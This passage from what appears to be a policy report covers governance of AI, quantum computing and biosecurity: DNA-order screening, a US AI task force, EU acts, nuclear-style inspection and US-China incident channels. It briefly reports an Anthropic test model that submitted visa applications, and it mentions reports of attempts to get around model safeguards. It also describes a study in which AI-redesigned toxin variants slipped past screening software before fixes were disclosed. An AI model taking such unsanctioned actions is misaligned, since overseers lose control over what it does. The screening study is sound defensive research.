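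The history of genetic engineering shows how much control over funding matters. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year. After researchers met at Asilomar in California in 1975, the NIH issued guidelines that required stricter laboratory containment for more dangerous experiments. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. The committee could relax the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, without waiting for Congress.

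The arrangement worked less well for experiments outside the laboratory. In 1983 the committee approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A judge blocked the test the following year because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The guidelines also bound only institutions that received NIH money, though many companies followed them by choice.

The White House responded in 1986 with a framework that divided biotechnology products among existing regulators according to their use. A genetically engineered drug went to the drug regulator and a pesticide to the EPA. This avoided a long fight over a new law, but an unusual product could fall outside every regulator's authority. In 2013 the Agriculture Department concluded that it had no authority over a plant engineered to glow, because its makers had not used any plant pest to create it.

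### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order genes online. Before shipping, many suppliers compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. AI makes the comparison harder because a protein-design model can generate a toxin that may work like a known one but has a different sequence.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft researchers. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants and tested these against suppliers' screening software, which missed many of them. The researchers told the software makers privately and withheld the details while the makers wrote fixes. The updated tools caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.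 This approach, known as coordinated disclosure, came from cybersecurity and suited the problem because a few companies could patch their software within months. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study measured how well the software recognised the designs, not how dangerous they were.

US screening policy has changed with the politics of AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the White House science office to write a screening framework, which it published in April 2024. The framework required buyers using federal research money to choose suppliers that screen, but it did not apply to purely private buyers. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed without a new version, which left suppliers unsure what the government expected of them.

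Attaching a biological safeguard to an AI order put the safeguard into effect sooner than a new law would have, but it also meant that a change in AI policy could disrupt it. A separate law on DNA purchases would be more durable and could cover private buyers. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks on these purchases in its Biotech Act in December 2025.

### The SI Force and the White House Accord

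The newest American body for coordinating AI policy is the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the four-member task force. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

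The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, but the charter does not assign it any new rules to write. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and risks from loss of control over models. These three categories are broader than most AI policy, but quantum computing is not one of them.

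Michael is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the penalty for a late report is unclear.

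The force also oversees the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits include external ones and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

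Existing law may already give parts of it some force. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, including by breaking a public promise about its products. A vague promise to have good controls would be hard to enforce this way, but a promise of a yearly outside audit would be much easier.

Clayton may also let the companies create a body to regulate themselves, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel its members. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair and which must approve most of its rules. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others take part. The stockbrokers'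 example supports him, and the EPA's experience with voluntary reports on nanomaterials suggests that voluntary schemes may work poorly without a regulator behind them.

An intelligence chief is a convenient chairman for work on secret findings because he can bring together people with security clearances. But one of the agencies he coordinates, the NSA, gains from keeping some weaknesses secret. None of the four leaders is from NIST or the health agencies, which have most of the civilian expertise in encryption and biology.

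The force's position in government is also fragile. It was set up to report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who has since left. Her departure has worried technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Approach Leaves Tech World Uncertain* (2026). By contrast, the National Cyber Director's office has existed since 2021 under a defence act cited by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), so a president cannot abolish it by announcement. A permanent AI agency looks unlikely for now. The administration's proposed AI legislation would promote innovation without new regulatory bodies and override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

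### American quantum policy

One of the two quantum orders of June 2026 sets up a national effort to build a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery and install at least one at an Energy Department site. The other replaces the encryption that such a machine might eventually break. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the signing that "innovation and security have to be balanced", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised an error-corrected, scientifically useful machine before the administration's term ends in January 2029, earlier than most of the evidence on hardware suggests.

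Different people lead the two efforts. The science adviser coordinates the first and must update the National Quantum Strategy by 19 December 2026. Each agency then has 30 days to report how it has aligned its programmes with the updated strategy. The White House order relies on two existing subcommittees, one for quantum science and one for its economic and security effects. The economic and security subcommittee must also recommend how agencies should share what they know about commercial quantum computers.

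The budget office and the National Cyber Director lead the replacement of encryption. The White House gave the budget office 90 days to issue instructions, but the office issued them within three days of the order, as Kelley (2026) reported in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*, presumably because officials had drafted them in advance. The budget office also has more influence than a coordinating committee because agencies need its support for their spending plans.

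The main link between the two efforts is a yearly report on how larger commercial machines affect national security, including the switch to new encryption. The report goes to the president through officials including Cairncross, who also helps run the SI Force's working group on the Accord. He could therefore connect news about AI, quantum hardware and encryption, which is useful but depends on one person having the time. A yearly report is also slow for such a fast-moving field, so the government could require an immediate update whenever new findings might change a migration deadline.

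### The EU's two acts

The EU has written a general law for AI and is now considering one for quantum technology. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that their models help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

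The Quantum Act, which the European Commission proposed on 25 November 2026, is mostly industrial policy. It would connect research institutes, widen access to quantum computers and identify suppliers on which Europe depends too heavily, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). It would also coordinate the move to post-quantum cryptography. The Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* presents that move and the industrial measures as one framework.

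*EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a planned initiative to link EU and national programmes around shared priorities. The proposal has no fixed budget and needs approval from both the European Parliament and the member states. It would also bar companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026). That might protect supply chains, but it could also deny European researchers the best available machine.

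The two acts would split responsibility for an encryption weakness discovered by AI among several authorities. The AI Office could examine the model that found it, while national cybersecurity agencies would deal with the affected systems and the Quantum Act's coordinators would handle replacing the encryption. Europe has more binding rules than the United States but similar trouble getting information from one office to another.

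### Whether quantum computing needs rules of its own

Some scholars want to set principles for quantum technology before it matures. The World Economic Forum published *Quantum Computing Governance Principles* in 2022, and Mauritz Kop and colleagues published *Ten principles for responsible quantum innovation* in 2024. Kop's group asks developers to treat information security as part of the technology and to anticipate malicious uses. Principles are quick to write, and funders can use them to question a project while it is still easy to change.

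General principles are less useful when they conflict. Openness would have favoured publishing Google's circuits for attacking elliptic curves, while security favoured withholding them. The researchers compromised by publishing only a proof that the circuits existed. A general list of principles would not have led them to that compromise, though it might have prompted them to look for one.

Another approach is to extend existing law. Elija Perrier's *The Quantum Governance Stack* (2022) surveys the available instruments, from treaties and statutes to technical standards, contracts and company policies, and arranges them in layers according to who can use them. Many laws already apply to quantum computing, including export controls, patent law and privacy rules.

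Existing data-security law could cover quantum threats without any new quantum law. EU privacy law requires protection that takes account of the "state of the art", and in 2015 a US appeals court confirmed that the FTC can act against companies with unreasonably poor security. Once post-quantum encryption is normal practice, a company that refuses to install it could break either rule.

Existing law works less well for governments that own a code-breaking machine. Surveillance law mainly controls who may collect messages. A 2014 US law generally requires agencies to delete certain private communications after five years but exempts encrypted ones, so an agency can keep those until a quantum computer can read them. Lawmakers could close this gap now, without knowing which kind of quantum computer will succeed, by requiring an agency to get a court's approval before it decrypts old messages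 it has stored from the country's own citizens.

Waiting to regulate is reasonable for most uses of quantum computers other than breaking encryption. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. A detailed law on quantum chemistry or finance would probably become outdated just as quickly. Waiting is a poor choice for encryption because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

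### Which tasks to join

Incident reporting has the most to gain from a joint system. Suppose 1% of the customers who attract some suspicion are planning an attack. One of these customers asks an AI company's model odd questions about a toxin, places an unusual order with a DNA supplier, and makes a strange request to a laboratory-equipment seller. If each sign is five times as common among attackers as among other customers, any one of them raises the probability of an attack to only about 5%. All three together raise it to 56%, provided the signs are independent. An office that saw all three reports would have enough evidence to act, even though no single company would.

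The danger to privacy is that, by the same calculation, 44% of the people with all three signs would be innocent. A shared office should therefore receive only reports above an agreed level of suspicion and delete those that uncover no wrongdoing.

Joint reporting would also save time. In the EU, one attack on an AI company could require several reports:

| Law | Event | First deadline | Recipient |
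|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Breach of personal data | 72 hours | Data-protection authority |
| NIS2 Directive | Serious incident at an important service | 24 hours | National cybersecurity authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product | 24 hours | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency |
| AI Act | Serious incident with one of the most capable models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |

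In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for many reports of this kind. But none of the four laws clearly covers a company that finds a mathematical weakness in encryption when no attack has taken place. The American order on encryption has a similar limit. It calls for a rule, due in draft by March 2027, that would require contractors' programmes for reporting flaws to cover cryptographic flaws. A contractor cannot repair a flaw in the underlying mathematics, so the rule should also specify whom the contractor must notify.

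Officials who set encryption deadlines need to know how quickly AI is improving code-breaking circuits, and biologists who expect mirror bacteria to take a decade to create need to know how quickly AI is advancing biology. A single office could supply both groups with forecasts. It should publish a range of views, because one wrong forecast could otherwise mislead every agency at once.

Some of the testing is worth combining. Testing whether an AI model can help with cryptanalysis and testing whether it can help with biological weapons both require access to the same unreleased model, secure computers and people who know how to get the best performance out of it. One team could arrange these, while mathematicians and biologists write separate tests and judge the results. The Energy Department's centre for measuring quantum computers can stay separate because its work has little in common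 with these tests.

Technical standards and licences should remain with specialists. The right size for an encryption key is unrelated to the right ventilation for a virus laboratory, and a rulebook covering both would be too vague to help with either. Governments also have reason to keep some jobs separate. An agency that promotes a technology should not decide whether it is safe, and one that exploits security weaknesses should not have the final say on revealing them.

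Even a useful central office can hold too much information. A database of every unfixed weakness in encryption, AI safeguards and DNA screening would be very valuable to a spy. The office could instead record who knows about each problem and who must act on it, and leave the technical details with the specialists.

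## International institutions for quantum computing, AI and other technologies

A national office can warn its own country's banks about weak encryption, but banks everywhere use the same encryption schemes. The most capable AI models belong to companies in a few countries. International bodies could help by assessing the science, setting standards, verifying that states keep their promises, giving poorer countries access to the technology, and warning about incidents.

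| Job | What exists in late 2026 | Main proposals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN panel and global dialogue on AI | Extend the UN's AI resolution to quantum technology | Reports are slow and cannot cover secret findings |
| Standards | International committees, NIST's algorithms | Agree on standards before writing laws | China is choosing its own algorithms |
| Verification | Inspectors for nuclear and chemical material | An atomic-style agency for quantum and AI | Inspectors cannot count knowledge |
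| Access | Open Quantum Institute at CERN | Share machines, knowledge and staff more widely | Conflict with export controls |
| Incident warning | US-China channel for AI incidents | A body that warns of failures in encryption | States gain from keeping some weaknesses secret |

### Scientific assessment

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific and not regulatory. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. They review the evidence, and all 193 member states can discuss it with companies and researchers in the dialogue.

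By December 2026, the panel had published a preliminary report (on 1 July) and the dialogue had met once (in Geneva on 6 and 7 July). The report covers seven areas, including security, the economy and human rights. It finds that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), and warns that the chance to write common rules may not last. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

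Governments can also use the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts wrote the February 2026 edition, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Such reports come out too slowly to keep up with attacks on encryption. The UN panel published its report four weeks before Anthropic announced the attack on HAWK, and months before the lattice papers. Researchers turned one of October's mathematical results into new attacks on lattices within five weeks. Independent scientists also cannot assess findings that companies and governments keep secret, as they did with the weaknesses announced in December. Short bulletins between reports would help with the delay but not the secrecy.

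The UN panel covers AI, so a discovery about quantum hardware falls outside its main subject. In March 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI that more than 120 states backed. Krause (2024), in *The UN Has Passed a Resolution to Make AI Safer*, wants the Assembly to extend it to quantum computing and quantum communication. He argues that governments usually consider rights only after companies have built and sold a technology, and that rivalry with China will make rules even harder to agree on later.

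Krause's point about timing is sound, but the AI resolution is a poor model. He is wrong to call quantum computing AI's "next variation", and a text about trustworthy AI systems offers little guidance on replacing encryption. General Assembly resolutions also do not bind states. Xianhong Hu of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, said in 2024 that there were already some 600 sets of AI principles, most of them alike, and that the difficulty was putting them into practice (Digital Watch, *Pioneering Responsible Global Governance for Quantum Technologies*, 2024). A quantum resolution would be more useful if it asked for something specific, such as for each state to publish a date for replacing the vulnerable encryption in its public services.

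### Standards

Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on quantum technologies in 2024. Its work includes agreeing on terms. Without an agreed definition of a logical qubit, if a treaty limited machines to 1,000 logical qubits, a state could claim that its 2,000 qubits did not count because they detected errors without correcting them. Inspectors and customs officers would need the same definition.

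Mateo Aboy, Urs Gasser, Glenn Cohen and Mauritz Kop argued in *Science* in August 2025 for a "standards-first" approach. They consider standards more flexible than laws at this early stage and easier to agree on across borders, according to the University of Cambridge. The Technical University of Munich (2025) adds that standards can come before regulation but do not replace it.

Setting standards early has a drawback, because nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will succeed. *'Scale Quantum, not bureaucracy'* draws on a year of observing standards meetings and nine interviews. It finds that starting too early complicates standards work, but also that formal meetings act as a "pressure valve" for tension between states. Engineers from rival countries can keep negotiating over technical details even when their governments agree on little else.

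Standards committees can also restrain a powerful member. In 2017 and 2018, delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel opposed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, that the NSA wanted ISO's encryption group to adopt. Some remembered that the agency was suspected of weakening an earlier random-number generator. The NSA withdrew the smaller versions of the ciphers, and the group then dropped the rest.

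A committee cannot stop a large country from adopting its own standards. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) warns that Chinese quantum communication networks may not work with European ones, and that American and European standards may also diverge. China has already begun to split encryption standards by choosing its post-quantum algorithms separately.

### How nuclear inspectors account for material

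Several proposals for verifying rules on AI and quantum computing take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Founded in 1957, the agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work somewhat like auditors in a warehouse. For each period they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, the missing half a kilogram may be a measurement error, and it is far less than the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1% would be 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs.

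Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and spot checks. If an operator has emptied five of 100 containers, inspectors who open 20 at random have a 68% chance of finding an empty one. The Stimson Center reports that the agency increasingly uses AI to analyse its surveillance data, and that quantum sensors may one day help inspectors detect hidden activity.

Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's members approved a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, but only in states that accept it.

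The IAEA's method relies on the fact that plutonium taken from a store is no longer there, whereas someone who steals a file usually leaves the original in place. Jacek Bylica-Kosmalski, chief of staff to the agency's head, described its work as "stuff that you can poke, you can touch, you can hold" in The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*.

### Kop's atomic agency for quantum and AI

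The most ambitious proposal comes from Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*. He wants a UN treaty modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an agency he calls "IAEA-Q" to verify it. States would make four commitments:

- They would not spread certain high-risk quantum technologies.
- They would later limit some quantum-enabled weapons, especially autonomous ones, and keep people in control of them.
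- They would respect every state's right to peaceful quantum research under safeguards.
- They would declare relevant activities and accept verification.

The agency would have an international board, a technical secretariat and specialised inspectors. Its staff would analyse states' declarations, monitor sites remotely or in person where states agreed, and report their findings to members and the UN. States with advanced research would have heavier obligations. Those that complied would get help with non-sensitive technology. Kop would also like countries to pool money and experts in a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

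He tries to correct two faults in the nuclear treaty. The treaty has never covered India, Pakistan or Israel, so he wants broader membership from the start. It also allowed five states to keep their bombs in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, so he wants limits on weapons and limits on their spread to advance together. To bring in China, he would offer a real share in writing the rules, access to markets through common standards, and protection against a sudden failure of encryption, which would harm every country.

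Kop raises most of the objections himself. "Weaponizable" quantum technology is much harder to define than bomb-grade uranium, because it includes software and algorithms. Companies and armies would resist inspectors in their laboratories, and early restrictions could obstruct useful research. He suggests a more practical path that starts with existing organisations, a non-binding UN declaration, technical standards, and cooperation between the United States and China on less sensitive science.

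That path is more convincing than the agency. States accept nuclear inspections partly because nobody has a reliable defence against nuclear attack. Post-quantum cryptography is a defence against a code-breaking quantum computer, and a treaty has less to protect as more systems adopt it. The nuclear bargain also offered help with reactors, which many countries wanted in the 1960s, whereas quantum computers still have few proven uses.

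Time is also short. Negotiators took more than a decade to agree on the chemical weapons treaty, but a code-breaking quantum computer could plausibly exist in the early 2030s. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, a treaty that defines dangerous machines in detail could be obsolete before it takes effect.

Kop's emphasis has changed. In *Before Q-Day*, Kop and Federici (2026) want the United States to reach "Quantum First" before China. They would put the National Security Council in charge, restrict exports of the components that take years to master, and open an American scientific quantum computer to trusted allies. They do not mention an atomic-style agency. A coalition of allies could still negotiate with China later, but Kop warned in the 2025 paper that treating the field as a zero-sum contest would sacrifice valuable cooperation.

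### What an inspector could count

An inspector would have some success with large machines and none with ideas.

| Place | What an inspector could count | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting quantum laboratory | Refrigerators, control channels, chips | Error rates, unless the laboratory allows tests |
| Neutral-atom quantum laboratory | Lasers, vacuum chambers | The number of usable qubits, unless the laboratory allows tests |
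| AI data centre | Chips, electricity use, network links | What the chips are calculating |
| Ordinary server | Nothing useful | A finished AI model, a code-breaking circuit or a mathematical proof |

A superconducting machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits would need a large cooling plant, and its builders would have to buy parts from a few suppliers. A neutral-atom machine would be easier to hide, because 10,000 atoms at a typical spacing of five micrometres fit in a square half a millimetre wide, and the lasers around them resemble those in many physics laboratories. For either machine, an inspector would have to run test programs to learn whether the qubits were good enough to break codes, and the owner could deliberately make the machine perform badly during the tests.

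Data centres are easier to count. A site with 100,000 AI chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a monitoring agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would develop today's export controls into a treaty. It cites the nuclear case, where the IAEA came first and the NPT strengthened it about a decade later.

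Counting chips could help to verify a limit on training very large models, but it would do almost nothing to detect cryptanalysis. Claude's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 over 60 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, that would have paid for at most about 560 chips for that long, or roughly half a percent of the site in the example, so an inspector could count every chip correctly and not know that the attack had happened.

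Once somebody has found an attack, its description fits in a file smaller than a photograph. Google's researchers could prove cryptographically that they had a code-breaking circuit without revealing it, but no state can prove that it has no secret attack on RSA. An inspector allowed to read every file would also learn the secrets that the rules were supposed to keep from spreading.

Schive and Banin, in *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, accept that verification is "inherently limited" in some fields, and recommend partial systems that reward good behaviour in the meantime. For quantum computing, such a system could cover the number and size of large machines, and perhaps the records of what customers ran on them, but not knowledge held by mathematicians or contained in AI models.

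### Chemical and biological weapons

Nearly every state has joined both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, but only the chemical one has an inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, watched states destroy their declared stockpiles, which they finished doing in 2023. Its inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none has done so. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons again afterwards. The organisation's investigators could not prevent those attacks, but they gathered evidence and publicly attributed several to the Syrian air force.

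The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and it has only a few officials in Geneva to support its members. The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. From 1995, negotiators spent six years drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

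The difference comes largely from the materials. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of chemicals, some of which have few other uses. Bacteria can multiply from a single vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Large quantum computers are closer to the chemical case because they are scarce and bulky. A mathematical attack is even harder to find than bacteria because there is no physical sample, so the American objections of 2001 would apply more strongly to it.

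### Access for poorer countries

Export controls on quantum technology widen what *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (2025) calls the "quantum divide" between countries. The Open Quantum Institute is the main international attempt to narrow it. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that links scientists and diplomats, developed the institute, and CERN hosts its pilot, which began in 2024. The institute's staff help researchers find ways to use quantum computers to advance the UN's development goals, in areas such as health and food, and try to involve countries that have no quantum computer.

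In the 2024 session that Digital Watch recorded, the philosopher of technology Pieter Vermaas argued that if quantum computers will soon break encryption, the whole world has to change its encryption, so international rules should help knowledge, people and machines cross borders. Neil Abroug, who was responsible for France's quantum strategy, agreed that no country can build a useful quantum computer alone. But he defended export controls, as long as they apply only to machines powerful enough to threaten security.

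Vermaas is right about encryption, but countries can replace it without sharing quantum computers, and NIST's standards are free to download. Poorer countries mostly lack the specialists and money to implement them. A fund for inventories of existing encryption, training and new equipment would protect more people than access to a quantum computer would. It could also win support for other rules, just as the IAEA's help with cancer treatment and crop research gives countries without nuclear ambitions a reason to value the agency.

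The institute's work carries little risk as long as no quantum computer can break a real encryption key. If it ever offered time on a machine that could, it would need the same checks on customers and programs as a commercial provider.

### The US-China talks of 2026

No government has a duty to notify others when it learns that widely used encryption has failed. A convention imposes a similar duty for nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, about which the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

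The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued that Washington would also learn from the talks how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

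Days later, President Xi visited Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That evening the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

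The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to strain relations.

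The sentences setting up the dialogue and the channel mention neither encryption nor quantum computing. The closest subject on the American agenda was cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, along with a suggestion that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information (The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). An AI system's discovery of a weakness in encryption might count as an incident, but the agreed wording does not define the term.

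The weaknesses announced in December would have been a good test of the channel, but the US government had a reason not to share them, since Chinese code-breakers would also learn from a warning where to look. A channel can also fail when only one side wants to use it, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

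### One broad body or several narrow ones

Kop's agency would cover quantum technology, AI and autonomous weapons. One broad body could hire experts who understand how these fields affect each other and would be less likely to overlook a danger that involves two of them. It could also broker deals in which a state accepts limits on quantum computers in return for a concession on AI.

The disadvantage of a single treaty is that a dispute over one subject can block agreement on all of them. Suppose states have an independent 60% chance of agreeing on each of three subjects. Separate negotiations would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of producing at least one agreement, while a single treaty that needs agreement on all three would have a 22% chance (0.6³). Trading concessions between subjects would raise the second figure, but probably not to 94%.

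Arms control has mostly developed through narrow bodies. Separate organisations cover nuclear material, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, each with inspectors trained for one job. Narrow bodies also seem the better choice for quantum computing and AI, because the possible rules are so different. They could still share forecasts and incident reports, as national regulators could. Enforcing a limit on large quantum computers would require physicists with access to laboratories, while issuing a warning about encryption would require a few trusted mathematicians and a mailing list.

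Some people think rivalry between the United States and China rules out both designs. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China wants to depend less on American technology. Each government suspects that the other would use inspections to spy and would cheat where inspectors could not look.

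The Cold War is evidence against the strongest version of this view. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and jointly drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. They cooperated because both feared an accidental war and neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

Encryption creates a weaker common interest. Both countries would suffer if criminals could forge bank signatures, but each would gain from being the only one able to read the other's messages. As China moves to its own algorithms, it will also have less to lose from a flaw in NIST's. Rivalry therefore makes a treaty against code-breaking very unlikely. It is less of an obstacle to technical standards, help for poorer countries, or warnings, which other countries could organise without either power.

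### An illustration: a small warning body

The design below is an illustration with invented numbers. Its only job would be to warn the public when widely used encryption is failing.

| Feature | Design |
|---|---|
| Members | Civilian cybersecurity or standards agencies from at least 12 countries, with 15 independent cryptographers as a technical panel |
| First trigger | Somebody finds an attack on a widely used public-key scheme that takes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps on ordinary computers |
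| Second trigger | A quantum computer breaks a 32-bit elliptic curve with full error correction |
| Third trigger | There is good evidence that somebody has used an attack on real systems |
| Powers | Check a claim, warn all members on the same day, and name the scheme publicly within 30 days |
| Limits | No power to inspect, to fine or to demand the method of an attack |
| Funding | $10 million a year from members, none of which pays more than 20% |

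Anyone who found an attack would name the scheme and estimate the computing resources needed to break it. Three members of the panel would check the claim on the discoverer's premises, so the method would not leave the building. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, could supply some of the experts. Members could extend the 30 days by up to 60 more only by a two-thirds vote, so no single intelligence agency could use the body to keep a weakness secret.

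The triggers would have filtered out most of the news of 2026, including the attacks on HAWK, seven-round AES and structured lattices. The rumoured attack on the P-256 curve would lead to a warning if it took 2⁹⁰ steps but not if it took 2¹¹⁰. The second trigger is set low because a 256-bit curve could be broken soon after a 32-bit one.

Running the panel for ten years would cost $100 million, about 1.4% of the White House's 2024 estimate of the cost of moving US civilian agencies to new encryption. A cap on each funder's contribution would let the panel survive if its largest funder left. AI companies would not contribute, because the panel would be judging their claims.

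Such a body could not detect a discoverer who stayed silent, but it would need only one discoverer to come forward. If four groups independently found the same weakness and each had a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. That calculation fails if all four answer to the same government and it orders them to keep quiet. The NSA is reportedly considering a first look at important findings, which could have that effect on American companies.

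Naming a weak scheme can also help attackers, so the panel would need discretion to recommend a delay. Members' own code-breakers would get the warning at the same time as their defenders, but they would not get the method.

Countries that rely on American encryption standards but have no leading AI laboratory would gain the most from the body, because in December 2026 they had to rely on public hints. Canada, Germany, Japan and others could start it without waiting for the United States or China, but it would learn about many weaknesses late until American and Chinese laboratories agreed to report to it.
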